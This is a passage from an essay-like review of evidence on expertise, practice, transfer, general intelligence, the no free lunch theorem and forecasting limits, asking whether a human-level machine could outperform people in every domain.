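The memory task tested only three players, and each saw only two shuffled middle-game boards. In later studies, experts remembered shuffled material better than novices, which changed one part of the result. Sala and Gobet (2016) statistically pooled many studies in a meta-analysis, *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, covering 903 people in fields such as chess, music and programming. The correlation between expertise and recall of shuffled material was 0.41, or 0.29 after adjusting for unpublished studies with weak results. This still fits the theory, because a random board contains a few familiar groups of pieces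 by chance, and a master knows many more groups than a novice.

Expertise outside chess seems to involve recognising patterns too. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala retells a case from the psychologist Gary Klein about a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The fire didn't respond as he expected, and the room was too hot and too quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and then the floor collapsed. The fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. Years of ordinary kitchen fires had taught him what one should be like, but that knowledge would not have helped him at chess.

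### Does practice in one field help in another?

If expertise consists largely of patterns from one domain, it should rarely transfer to distant domains. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth predicted this in 1901, arguing that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements. Still, chess players score about half a standard deviation (7 or 8 IQ points) higher on tests of cognitive ability than people who don't play. This could be because chess improves cognitive ability or because people with higher ability are more likely to take it up.

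Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, tried to settle this with meta-analyses of experiments in which children learned chess or music or trained their working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. The training appeared to help. Compared with other children, those who learned chess gained 0.34 standard deviations on tests of thinking and schoolwork, those who learned music 0.16, and those who trained their working memory 0.12.

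But the gains depended on what the comparison group did. In the weaker experiments, those children did nothing special, so the trained group may have done better because they were excited or expected to improve. In the stronger experiments, the comparison group did some other new activity. The table gives the gains in standard deviations.

| Training and what it was meant to improve | Gain over children who did nothing special | Gain over children who did another activity |
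|---|---|---|
| Music, for other abilities and schoolwork | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory, for other abilities and schoolwork | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory, for other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

In the stronger experiments, training still improved closely related skills (near transfer), but the benefit to unrelated skills (far transfer) almost disappeared. For music training, the remaining far-transfer gain is equivalent to less than half an IQ point. There is less evidence on chess, because only one study gave the comparison group another activity, and it found a gain of 0.10.

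Some researchers dispute these conclusions. Bigand and Tillmann (2022) reanalysed the data from a later meta-analysis of music training by Sala and Gobet, and argued that Sala and Gobet's choices had led them to underestimate far transfer. The experiments also tested particular kinds of training in children, so they can't rule out transfer from everything a person learns. Reading, for example, helps with law, cookery and chess, because people can learn about all three from books. Thorndike and Woodworth would expect this, since reading is a common element of many tasks. A learner who already has many such elements starts a new subject with an advantage, but still has most of the subject to learn.

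### How much practice explains

The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and his colleagues argued in 1993 that deliberate practice, meaning structured work on improving one's performance, largely explains why some people perform better than others. They studied violinists and estimated that by age 20 the best had practised for more than 10,000 hours, the good ones about 7,800 and the least accomplished about 4,600.

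Macnamara et al. (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, tested this claim with a meta-analysis of 88 studies and 11,135 people. They squared the correlation between practice and performance to get the share of the differences in performance that practice accounts for. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives the corrected figures: 14% overall, 24% in games, 23% in music, 20% in sports, 5% in education and 1% in the professions. The figure for professions is the least reliable because it came from only 321 people.

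Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, replied that many of the 88 studies had measured the wrong kind of practice. When they kept only the studies that met their own criteria, practice explained 29% of the differences in performance. They also corrected for measurement error, because people misremember how much they practised, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no error. The correction raised their correlation from 0.54 to 0.78, so practice explained 61% of the differences.

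Hambrick and colleagues point out that this correction assumed a reliability of only 0.60 for the practice estimates, although Ericsson had earlier put it at 0.70 or more. If the reliability is 0.80 for both practice and performance, the share of the differences in performance that practice explains falls to about 46%. Estimates of this share range from about a seventh to three-fifths, depending on which studies are included and how reliably people are assumed to remember their practice, which leaves at least two-fifths to other causes.

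These percentages measure how much of the difference in skill between people practice explains, not how much practice helps any one person. Suppose every student at a flying school trains for 200 hours. The amount of training then explains none of the differences in their skill, though none of them could have landed a plane without training. Nobody disputes that training is necessary or that it can have huge effects. One college student, for example, went from remembering 7 random digits to remembering 79 after more than 200 hours of practice.

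People need very different amounts of practice to reach the same level of skill. Hambrick and colleagues describe a study of 90 members of a Buenos Aires chess club in which one player became a master after about 3,000 hours of practice and another after more than 23,600. The players estimated their hours from memory, so the true range may be narrower, but recall errors are unlikely to explain a nearly eightfold difference. Ackerman (2013) is right that it is no longer credible to attribute expertise entirely to talent or entirely to practice.

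Practice also helps more in some activities than in others. Macnamara and her co-authors found that it explained 24% of the differences in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, but only 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency (these are their original figures, which they later corrected slightly). Feedback also matters. Sotala cites a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants performed well, but stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists performed badly. Forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, while parole officers never find out what the prisoners who stayed in prison would have done if released.

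### Test scores and job performance

The best-known evidence that general ability matters outside the laboratory comes from hiring. In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general mental ability and overall job performance at 0.51, among the highest for any way of choosing employees. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that psychologists had considerably overestimated such correlations, and put the one for general ability at 0.31. On that estimate, general ability would account for about 10% of the variation in job performance, rather than 26%.

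They disagreed with the earlier work over a correction for range restriction. If a company hires only people with high test scores, its employees will all have similar scores, and the test will seem to predict little. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards to estimate what it would be among all applicants. If r is the correlation among employees, and applicants' scores are U times as spread out as employees' scores, the usual formula is

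corrected correlation = rU ÷ √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

With r = 0.25 and U = 1.5, the corrected figure is 0.36. If the company didn't use the test or anything like it to choose its staff, U will be close to 1, and the figure should stay near 0.25.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain that about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job and had almost never been hired on the basis of that test. Earlier researchers applied the large correction to these studies anyway. Sackett's team also report a newer meta-analysis by Griebe and colleagues, covering 113 studies from this century, with a correlation of only 0.23. Griebe's team suggest that factory work, which dominated the older data, has given way to jobs where teamwork matters more.

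In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) object to leaving out the correction, because range restriction can matter even among people who already have the job. Sackett's team agree that it can, but only if the employer chose a small fraction of applicants using something that correlates very strongly with the test, and they think few of the studies met those conditions. Other critics say that any estimate should allow for how complex the job is. The exact figure remains in dispute, but even the 1998 estimate is far below the level at which the ablest applicant would reliably become the best employee.

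Measures of job-specific skill now predict job performance better than measures of general ability do. Structured interviews correlate with performance at 0.42 and tests of job knowledge at 0.40. Years of experience correlate at only 0.07, which suggests that time spent in a job is not the same as practice. A cook who has made the same six dishes for 20 years, for example, may have learned little after the first year.

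General ability predicts performance much better while people are still learning, as in higher education or job training. Sackett and colleagues call it the best available predictor for jobs with long and expensive training, though nobody has yet rechecked those older figures for the same error in the correction. If the pattern holds up, it fits the distinction between learning ability and skill, because general ability would matter most while people are acquiring a skill and less once they have it.

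### Ability and practice together

Most of this research compares people at one moment, so it can't easily show how ability and practice combine over time. Vaci, Edelsbrunner and colleagues (2019), in *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development*, followed chess players throughout their careers. They found that, with the same amount of practice, more intelligent players improved faster, reached a higher peak and declined less in old age. A news report from the University of Graz, where some of the team worked, adds that numerical intelligence helped most, general visual-spatial thinking hardly mattered, and neither replaced practice.

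The higher peak means that ability did more than save time. In Chollet's terms, the abler players had more potential and also learned more efficiently, so a less able player might not have caught up by practising for longer. But intelligence wasn't randomly assigned, and abler people may also find better coaches or practise in better ways.

Ability thus works partly by increasing how much people gain from practice, an effect that can't help someone who hasn't practised at all. This supports the first part of Wang's position, since people who are good at learning in general can still be very bad at a particular skill, and nobody is the best at everything. But the evidence also partly supports his opponents, because skills correlate and better learners gain more from each hour of practice. If a machine learned somewhat better than people and had equal practice, we should expect it to beat them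 in most domains, though probably not all.

### How far this carries over to machines

The subjects of all these studies were human, so they had roughly the same kind of brain, which is probably one reason their abilities correlate. Astral Codex Ten lists schooling, nutrition, lead exposure and the condition of the brain's wiring as things that raise or lower many abilities at once. An engineer can improve a machine's memory a thousandfold without changing its hearing, so a machine with human-like functions could have much more uneven abilities than any healthy person. Evidence about people can't show whether AI systems' test scores share a general factor.

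An Astral Codex Ten post argues that abilities also rise together across species and across AI models. Humans beat chimpanzees at both halves of the SAT, and the language model GPT-4 beats the earlier GPT-2 at both. This is a good reason to expect improvements in AI to be broad, but not to expect them to extend to every ability, and the post also notes that humans don't outdo chimpanzees in every way.

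People also vary within a narrow range, which can weaken correlations just as hiring only high scorers does. Among elite athletes, practice explains only 1% of the differences in performance, partly because all of them have practised so much. Correlations from human data may similarly understate the effect of having far more ability or practice than any human. The slowest of the chess masters in Buenos Aires needed about eight times as many hours of practice as the fastest. OpenAI Five played 45,000 years of Dota 2, which is more than 16,000 times as many hours as the slowest master needed. Studies of people can't show how much that amount of practice would help a system that learns as well as a person.

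The biggest difference between people and machines may be that people have only one short life. Someone who works 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years works 80,000 hours. Ericsson estimated that winning an international piano competition takes around 25,000 hours (reported in Ericsson and Harwell). At that rate, a person who did nothing else could learn only three such skills in a working life. People therefore specialise partly because they run out of time, and we shouldn't assume that a machine would have to specialise for the same reason. With weak far transfer, it would still have to learn each domain more or less separately, but it might have enough time to do so.

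Other limits come from the domain itself rather than from human brains or lifespans. Sotala expects that AI systems could find patterns people miss, because they could use more data and follow several lines of thought at once. But he argues that they would still have to learn a domain's regularities much as human experts do, since no system can calculate every possibility. If a domain has few regularities or gives no clear feedback, more practice won't help much. For example, a machine doing the parole officer's job would never see what the prisoners who stayed in prison would have done if released.

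## Do intelligence and performance have upper limits?

Practice stops helping when a domain gives no feedback. Some researchers think there are also limits that no amount of practice or hardware could remove, and that these would keep machines from far surpassing people. That follows only if people are already close to those limits.

### The no free lunch theorem

One proposed limit comes from a theorem about search that David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997. In search, an algorithm tries one input after another to find good values of an unknown function.

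Let X be a finite set of inputs, Y a finite set of values, and f a function that gives each input a value. A search algorithm picks inputs one at a time, never the same one twice, and can use the values it has seen so far to choose the next input. After m picks it has seen a sequence of m values, d. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, and for any m and d,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where each sum runs over every possible function from X to Y. So if all functions are equally likely, every sequence of values is as likely with one algorithm as with the other. Any score that depends only on those values therefore has the same average for both.

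Suppose each of three boxes in a row is either empty or contains a coin, so there are eight possible arrangements. Ines and Omar may each open two boxes. Ines always opens the left box and then the middle one. Omar opens the left box first, then the right one if he found a coin and the middle one if he didn't.

| Boxes with coins | Coins Ines finds | Coins Omar finds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
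| Right | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 1 |
| Middle and right | 1 | 1 |
| Left | 1 | 1 |
| Left and right | 1 | 2 |
| Left and middle | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

Omar's cleverer-looking rule gains a coin in one arrangement but loses one in another, which is how the theorem got its name. Any other rule for opening two boxes would also find eight coins in total.

The result depends on counting all eight arrangements equally. If Ines and Omar learn that neighbouring boxes never both contain coins, three arrangements are ruled out. Over the other five, Ines finds three coins and Omar finds four, so his rule is now better.

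The theorem also compares only searches of the same length. Someone who opened all three boxes would find at least as many coins as Ines or Omar in every arrangement, and 12 across all the arrangements. So even across all possible functions, the theorem doesn't rule out a machine outperforming people if it has more experience than they do.

### Are people specialists?

Chollet drew on the theorem in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, which disputes the idea that a machine could rapidly improve itself far beyond the human level. He argued that general intelligence doesn't exist, because no algorithm beats chance across all possible problems. In his view, human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus. He doubted that a newborn human brain put into an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, because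 the brain comes with built-in expectations of grasping hands and eyes on a moving head.

Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv take a similar view in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They think people seem general only because we can't see our own blind spots. They say Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better.

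LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, had already said this more bluntly on a podcast. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said of humans at chess, "We suck", and explained that we lack the memory to search through enough possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he said the brain is roughly a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program given enough time and memory. He argued that a brain could therefore learn anything a computer can, given enough time, memory and data.

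Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Some arithmetic supports this. Ten yes-or-no inputs can be combined in 1,024 ways, so there are 2^1024 functions that turn them into a yes or a no, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of these functions have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise its 1,024 answers.

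The two sides therefore agree about finite systems and disagree mainly about what should be called "general". If Hassabis is right, people and machines can both learn any domain in principle, but either could still do better than the other in a limited time. For example, a person could match a chess engine by working through its program with pencil and paper. If the engine takes ten billion steps to choose a move, the person would need more than 300 years at one step a second.

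### Yudkowsky's coins

Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), arguing that the theorem says little about a world with as much structure as ours. His main example is a method for predicting coin flips, Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose a coin may be biased, and at the start every degree of bias is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, the probability that the next flip will be heads is

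(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails, it gives 5/6. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time, after 200 flips there will be about 146 heads, and the rule gives 147/202, or about 0.73.

A second rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It does slightly better than Laplace's rule on this coin because it doesn't have to learn anything. But if the next coin lands heads only 7% of the time, Laplace's rule will soon give a probability close to 0.07, while the second rule will still give 0.73.

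Neither rule would be any use if all sequences of flips were equally likely. In that case, a thousand heads followed by a tail would be as likely as a thousand heads followed by another head, so past flips would not help predict the next one. The no free lunch theorem averages over worlds like this. In our world, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row will probably land heads again.

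Yudkowsky therefore thinks we can call some learners more general than others, meaning they handle more of the patterns that the world actually produces. Laplace's rule is more general than the fixed one, and a person is more general still. Given the sequence HTTHTTHTT, the rule would settle on a one-in-three chance of heads, but a person would see the pattern and predict each flip almost perfectly. Solomonoff induction is at the far end, an ideal method that no real computer could run. It uses every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight.

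The coin examples also apply to Chollet's octopus. A version of Laplace's rule could start as if 72 heads and 26 tails had already come up. Its first prediction would be 0.73, the same as the fixed rule's. With the coin that lands heads 7% of the time, its prediction would fall to about 0.13 after 1,000 flips and 0.08 after 10,000. Both rules are specialised, but only the fixed one can't adapt. Yudkowsky says we don't know which of them the human brain's control of movement resembles. He expects that people who had to steer an octopus-like robot from a console would learn to do it, as they learn to drive cars and fly planes.

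He is right that the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that surpasses people at chess, translation and surgery, since these all have plenty of structure. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* dismisses the theorem for much the same reason, because an intelligence needs to do well only in most environments. A stronger theorem showing that it is very hard to generalise even that far would be a serious obstacle, but the post only raises the possibility that one might hold.

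But a more general learner doesn't have to be better at everything. People who bet on a biased coin often see streaks and patterns that aren't there. Laplace's rule can't make that mistake, so it could easily beat a person at this task, even though the person is a far more general learner.

### Would a specialist always beat a generalist?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialised systems will beat general ones because energy is finite, and a system that spreads its energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. They point out that animals and plants face similar trade-offs, as adaptations that help in one habitat are often harmful in another. In machine learning, training a system on several tasks can help if the tasks have a common structure, but it can also make the system worse at some of them, an effect researchers call negative transfer.

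People do only finitely many things, but the argument still has some force when the list is long. In the example of two equal learners, h hours of practice give a skill of 100 × h ÷ (h + 1,000). On that curve, a specialist who spends 9,000 hours on one domain reaches 90, while a generalist who spreads the same hours evenly over nine domains reaches only 50 in each.

The comparison changes if the generalist has more time. With 90,000 hours, it can spend 10,000 on each domain and reach 91 in all nine, which would put it ahead of nine human specialists with 9,000 hours each. The specialists have 81,000 hours between them, so the generalist needs about as much experience as all of them combined if it learns no faster than they do and practice in one domain doesn't help in the others. Even if specialists win at equal resources, a machine with far greater resources could still outperform human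 specialists.

A general AI can also contain specialised parts. Goldfeder and his co-authors say that an AI that has to "fold proteins *and* fold laundry" won't match a specialist at protein folding unless it develops such parts. This is a large exception because, as they note, some language models already send each query to a different subset of their parameters, the adjustable numbers that encode what a model has learned.

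A machine could also use a separate specialist program, such as AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. The machine would only have to know when to run AlphaFold and what to do with the answer, not understand how proteins fold. If no suitable program existed, a machine that was good at programming could write one, much as people wrote AlphaFold.

But if a machine may use AlphaFold, a biologist should be allowed to use it too, and then both get the same prediction. To outperform the biologist, the machine would have to do better at the rest of the job, such as choosing which protein to study. The result of the comparison can therefore depend on whether tools count as part of a system's skill.

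Goldfeder and his co-authors don't think specialisation will keep people ahead of machines. They propose that AI research aim for a system that can learn to outperform humans at "any task humans can do". They object to the word "general" and to building one undivided system for every task, but they are more confident than Wang that machines can surpass us in any given domain.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that trade-offs in evolved brains needn't constrain artificial ones, which is another reason not to infer the limits of machines from those of animals. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, whereas a company that wants its AI to be good at both law and chemistry can buy more computers.

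### Is there a ceiling on learning ability?

Wang's conjecture that learning mechanisms can't get much better than ours resembles an idea Chollet later posted on social media, which Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared improving it to making a ball rounder, where further work makes little difference once the ball is nearly round.

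Chollet's 2019 measure of intelligence is how efficiently a learner converts experience into skill. This efficiency must have a maximum for any given set of problems, because no learner can extract more information than the data contain. This argument does not establish whether people are anywhere near that maximum.

Suppose they are, and the human brain is 80% as efficient as the best possible learner. A perfect machine would then get as much from four hours of practice as a person gets from five. On the learning curve used above, 4,000 hours of practice bring a person to a skill of 80 and the machine to 83. That lead is small, but a machine that had it in every domain would be better than people at everything.

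The machine could also pull ahead by practising for longer, as system C did in the example of the equal learners, so a ceiling on learning ability doesn't by itself limit skill. Even if Wang and Chollet are right about that ceiling, it would stop machines from surpassing people only where machines can't get more experience than people.

Chollet anticipates part of this reply. According to Towell, Chollet accepts that machines will have advantages in speed and memory, but says people can get most of these from external tools. Towell answers that a notebook can store 500 variables but doesn't help anyone think about all of them at once. People can hold only about seven items in mind, so they miss patterns that depend on hundreds. He cites AlphaFold, which solved a problem that biologists had failed to solve for decades.

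AlphaFold is good evidence that machines can reach skills beyond ours, but weak evidence that they can learn better than we do. It learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories, and nobody knows how well a person who could study them all would do. Chollet could also count AlphaFold as one of our external tools.

Working memory may limit human thought. Sotala cites Gary Klein's estimate that people's mental simulations contain about three causes and six steps, whereas computer models can have thousands of variables. But he adds that working memory differs from a computer's memory, and that adding chips to a computer simulating a brain wouldn't increase the simulated brain's working memory. People with better working memory may simply be better at ignoring what doesn't matter. A human-like machine could therefore have the same limit unless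 its designers found a different way to organise its thinking.

### What chimpanzees can't tell us about people

In his 2017 essay, Chollet offered evidence that intelligence has limits. If the brain determined how well someone solves problems, he argued, people with exceptionally high IQs would have extraordinary power and solve problems that everyone else thought impossible, but they mostly live fairly normal lives. He inferred that a superhuman AI in a human body wouldn't develop greater abilities than a clever person.

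Yudkowsky replied that people are too alike for this to work. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than anyone else's, and he couldn't have been born with complex mental machinery that other people lacked. If an ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. That is too few for natural selection to build it up. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species, and the differences between people are variations on one design.

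He then applied Chollet's reasoning to chimpanzees. The cleverest chimpanzee isn't much more powerful than the others and has never built a rocket, yet humans, who are also primates, have reached the Moon. The range of ability within a species therefore doesn't show what is possible outside it. The Go program AlphaGo Zero is a more direct counterexample, because after three days of playing against itself it was better at Go than any human had ever been.

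This shows that we can't infer a ceiling from human variation, but it doesn't show how far above human level intelligence could go. Much of the difference between us and chimpanzees comes from what people have learned from one another over thousands of years. Chollet himself pointed out that a clever human who grew up in the jungle would know little more than any other ape. Reaching the Moon took skill and experience as well as learning ability.

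Experience can't explain the whole gap between chimpanzees and humans, because chimpanzees don't acquire human abilities even after intensive training. So learning ability improved greatly at least once between their level and ours. Another large improvement may be possible, but the first could also have been a threshold that a species crosses only once, such as becoming able to learn anything that language can describe. If Hassabis is right that people can already learn anything computable, no further threshold of that kind remains, although a machine could still learn much faster.

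There is some evidence against a limit just above human intelligence. Sotala notes that a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so a modest increase in size, together with better organisation, produced a huge difference in results. Evolution may have stopped at our level because bigger heads make birth more dangerous and bigger brains need more food, and nothing suggests that it had run out of possible improvements. But this doesn't show how much better the best possible learner would be, so Wang's conjecture remains open.

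A different argument is that learning gets harder as knowledge grows. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, uses it against forecasts that extend AI's recent progress into the future, and Chollet made a similar point about science, where training takes longer and specialities get narrower. But diminishing returns slow a learner down without stopping it at the human level in particular. Mukunda's own opening example is that in three years OpenAI's models went from being good at grade-school mathematics to solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Even if learning got harder along the way, the models still passed the point where mathematicians had been stuck since the 1930s.

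### Games with a best possible result

Some limits on performance come from the task rather than the learner. In 2007 a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer proved that draughts, like noughts and crosses, is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The best human players came close to this standard. When the world champion Marion Tinsley played Schaeffer's program Chinook in 1994, all six games were draws before illness forced him to withdraw.

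Even in a game like this, one player can be better than another. Perfect play guarantees a draw, but not a win against someone who makes mistakes. A program that steers weaker opponents into confusing positions will win more often than one that only avoids losing. Against Tinsley, however, a better player may have had almost nothing left to gain.

Chess also has a best possible result, but people are far from it. *Davidmanheim's Shortform* (Davidmanheim, 2025) uses the game to illustrate a superintelligence of bounded complexity. AlphaZero plays far better than any human, but it is still playing chess, and people can mostly follow what it is doing. The example suggests a limit on how strange superhuman play can become, but the gap in results is still large.

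Many everyday tasks have an upper limit that people already reach. No machine can count change more accurately than a cashier who gets it right, or spell "cat" better than a child who spells it correctly. A machine can do these tasks faster or more cheaply, or make fewer mistakes over a million attempts. Whether that makes it superior depends on whether speed, cost and reliability count, as with Bostrom's "weak superintelligence", a human-level mind that runs faster.

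### The limits of prediction

Prediction has a less obvious limit. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow into large forecast errors. Suppose the errors double every two days, and a forecast made with current instruments becomes useless once they have grown a thousandfold. That forecast will last about 20 days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would extend it to about 40 days, and each further 20 days would require another thousandfold improvement.

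Sotala says Anderson and Lawrence use this kind of reasoning to argue that greater intelligence soon stops helping. He accepts that uncertain data, imperfect models and limited computing time make long-term forecasts less accurate. Greater intelligence can produce better models and use computing time more efficiently, but it can't recover measurements that nobody took. Still, he argues that the existence of limits doesn't show that people are near them, or that a machine would take long to go from below our level to above it.

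Sotala's best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run. Sotala reports that the most accurate participants, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other forecasters were about events 100 days away. At least some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so they were probably not considering vastly more factors than everyone else. The other forecasters can't have been close to the limit, since people with similar brains made more accurate forecasts about events three times as far away.

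Forecasters' accuracy is usually measured with the Brier score. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability p, given everything anyone could know at the time, and a forecaster gives it probability q, the expected score is

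p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is luck, which no forecaster can remove, and the second is the forecaster's own error. If p is 0.7, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average (lower is better), someone who says 60% scores 0.22, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Even a perfect forecaster can therefore beat the other two by only a small margin.

How much of an outcome is luck depends on what anyone can know about it. Rain on a given day may be almost unpredictable three weeks ahead and nearly certain the evening before. Sotala points out that weather forecasting was largely guesswork until meteorologists had modern theories and methods. He expects that more capable AI systems could similarly find order in things that look random to us, including the behaviour of individuals. One study found that a program using people's Facebook "likes" could judge their personalities slightly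 more accurately than their friends could.

Forecasting in teams also helps. In the Good Judgment Project, teams that pooled information beat individuals with similar training by 0.05 to 0.10 points in the first year and 0.02 to 0.08 in the second. These figures use a version of the Brier scale on which scores are twice as large as those above. Sotala suggests that an AI could go further by researching many parts of a question at once, without the delays people face in reading one another's notes.

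AI systems have been catching up with the best human forecasters. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters still led on ForecastBench, its test of predictions about real events. Their difficulty-adjusted Brier score was 0.081, and the best language model's was 0.101 (lower is better). The institute projected from the trend that models would catch up in about late 2026. Models have improved a great deal since that report, so the superforecasters' lead may already have gone. But no AI could beat their score on those questions by more than 0.081 points, because a Brier score can't be lower than zero, and part of the 0.081 is luck.

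Extremely rare events are harder for everyone to predict. The writer Nassim Taleb argues that unforeseen shocks drive much of history. Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner reply that people can often predict what follows from a shock they didn't foresee. Someone who failed to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001 could still have made a good forecast of whether the United States would threaten the Taliban with military action. If an AI had no more warning of such shocks than we do, it could still outperform us by working out their consequences sooner.

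### Questions the evidence doesn't settle

Sometimes the evidence fits two answers equally well, even when the event has already happened. Suppose two diseases are equally common and both cause exactly the symptoms a patient has. A good doctor should give each disease a probability of 50%, and so should a machine. However intelligent the machine is, it can't tell which disease the patient has from those symptoms alone.

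The machine might still do better by thinking of a blood test that would distinguish the two diseases, but that is a different task, and it needs a laboratory and a willing patient. In history, there may be no equivalent test. If either of two people could have written an unsigned letter, and everything else they wrote has burned, a historian who admits to not knowing which of them wrote it has already given the best available answer.

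Other questions, such as which of two good novels is better, have no single correct answer. A machine can surpass people at writing novels only by some standard, such as sales or the opinion of a panel of critics. If half the critics prefer long books and half prefer short ones, no book will be every critic's favourite.

### Which limits would keep a machine from winning?

In some tasks, such as counting change or playing noughts and crosses, the people a machine is compared with already get the best possible result. The machine can at best tie with them, so it can't be strictly better. A long list of narrow tasks will almost certainly include some like these, so no machine can be strictly better than people at everything on it. But people can't beat a machine that also performs optimally, and if we follow Yudkowsky in accepting optimal performance as enough, ties don't count against the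 machine.

Broader domains make ties less common. If "board games" is one item on the list, a machine that wins at chess and Go will come out ahead despite its draws at noughts and crosses.

The no free lunch theorem implies that, if we count every possible function equally, a machine that does better than an equally experienced person on some functions must do worse on others. But that is an unusual condition, because nearly all possible functions are patternless ones that nobody has a reason to learn.

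A ceiling on learning ability and the luck in forecasting limit how far ahead a machine can get, but they don't prevent it from getting ahead. This matters more for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which has to exceed human performance "greatly", than for superiority in every domain, where any lead is enough. A small lead can also be hard to detect. If every event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster will beat someone who always says 60% by an average of 0.01 points, but we would need more than 300 independent questions to be reasonably confident that the difference wasn't luck.

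## Could speed, copying and shared memory make a human-level machine superhuman?

A machine needs only a small lead in each domain to surpass people at everything, and it could get that lead without learning any better than they do. In the example of the equal learners, system C beat A and B in every domain because it had practised far more. The strongest argument that human-level AI will become superhuman is that a real machine could also practise far more than people do.

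Suppose engineers build a machine that learns exactly as well as a typical adult. They can run it on faster chips to give it years of practice in weeks. Once it has learned a skill, they can copy it onto as many computers as they have, and the copies can all work at the same time. The machine doesn't retire or die, so it can keep what it has learned. If the copies can also combine what they learn separately, one machine could have the experience of a thousand careers, while each person still has to learn from scratch. The machine would then surpass people wherever more experience helps, even though its learning ability is only human.

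AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints Bostrom's list of ten such advantages from *Superintelligence*. For example, a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Unlike brains, processors also don't tire after a few hours of work or start to decline after a few decades.

Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at jobs that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually create the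 other two. Faster chips could turn a human-level machine into a speed superintelligence, and copying it might produce a collective one, but a quality superintelligence requires a better mind.

### Running faster

Suppose a skill takes a person 10,000 hours to learn, and the learner spends 1,000 of them waiting for the world to respond. Dough has to rise, or a customer has to reply. A faster mind shortens the other 9,000 hours but not the waiting. If a skill takes H hours, including W hours of waiting, a mind that runs s times as fast as a person's needs

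(H − W) ÷ s + W

hours. A mind 50 times faster than a person's needs 9,000 ÷ 50 + 1,000 = 1,180 hours, so it learns the skill about 8.5 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast mind would need the 1,000 hours of waiting, so it could never be more than ten times as fast.

Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. Sotala (2012) states it in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* for a program that runs on n processors instead of one. If the processors can share a fraction f of the work, the program runs 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast. With f = 0.9 and n = 50, the answer is again about 8.5.

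The table shows how the gain depends on waiting. The last column gives the fast mind's skill when a person who started at the same time has practised for 9,000 hours and reached a skill of 90. It uses the learning curve from the example of the equal learners.

| Waiting, out of 10,000 hours | Hours the fast mind needs | Gain | Fast mind's skill when the person reaches 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 50 times | 99.8 |
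| 100 | 298 | 34 times | 99.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,180 | 8.5 times | 98.7 |
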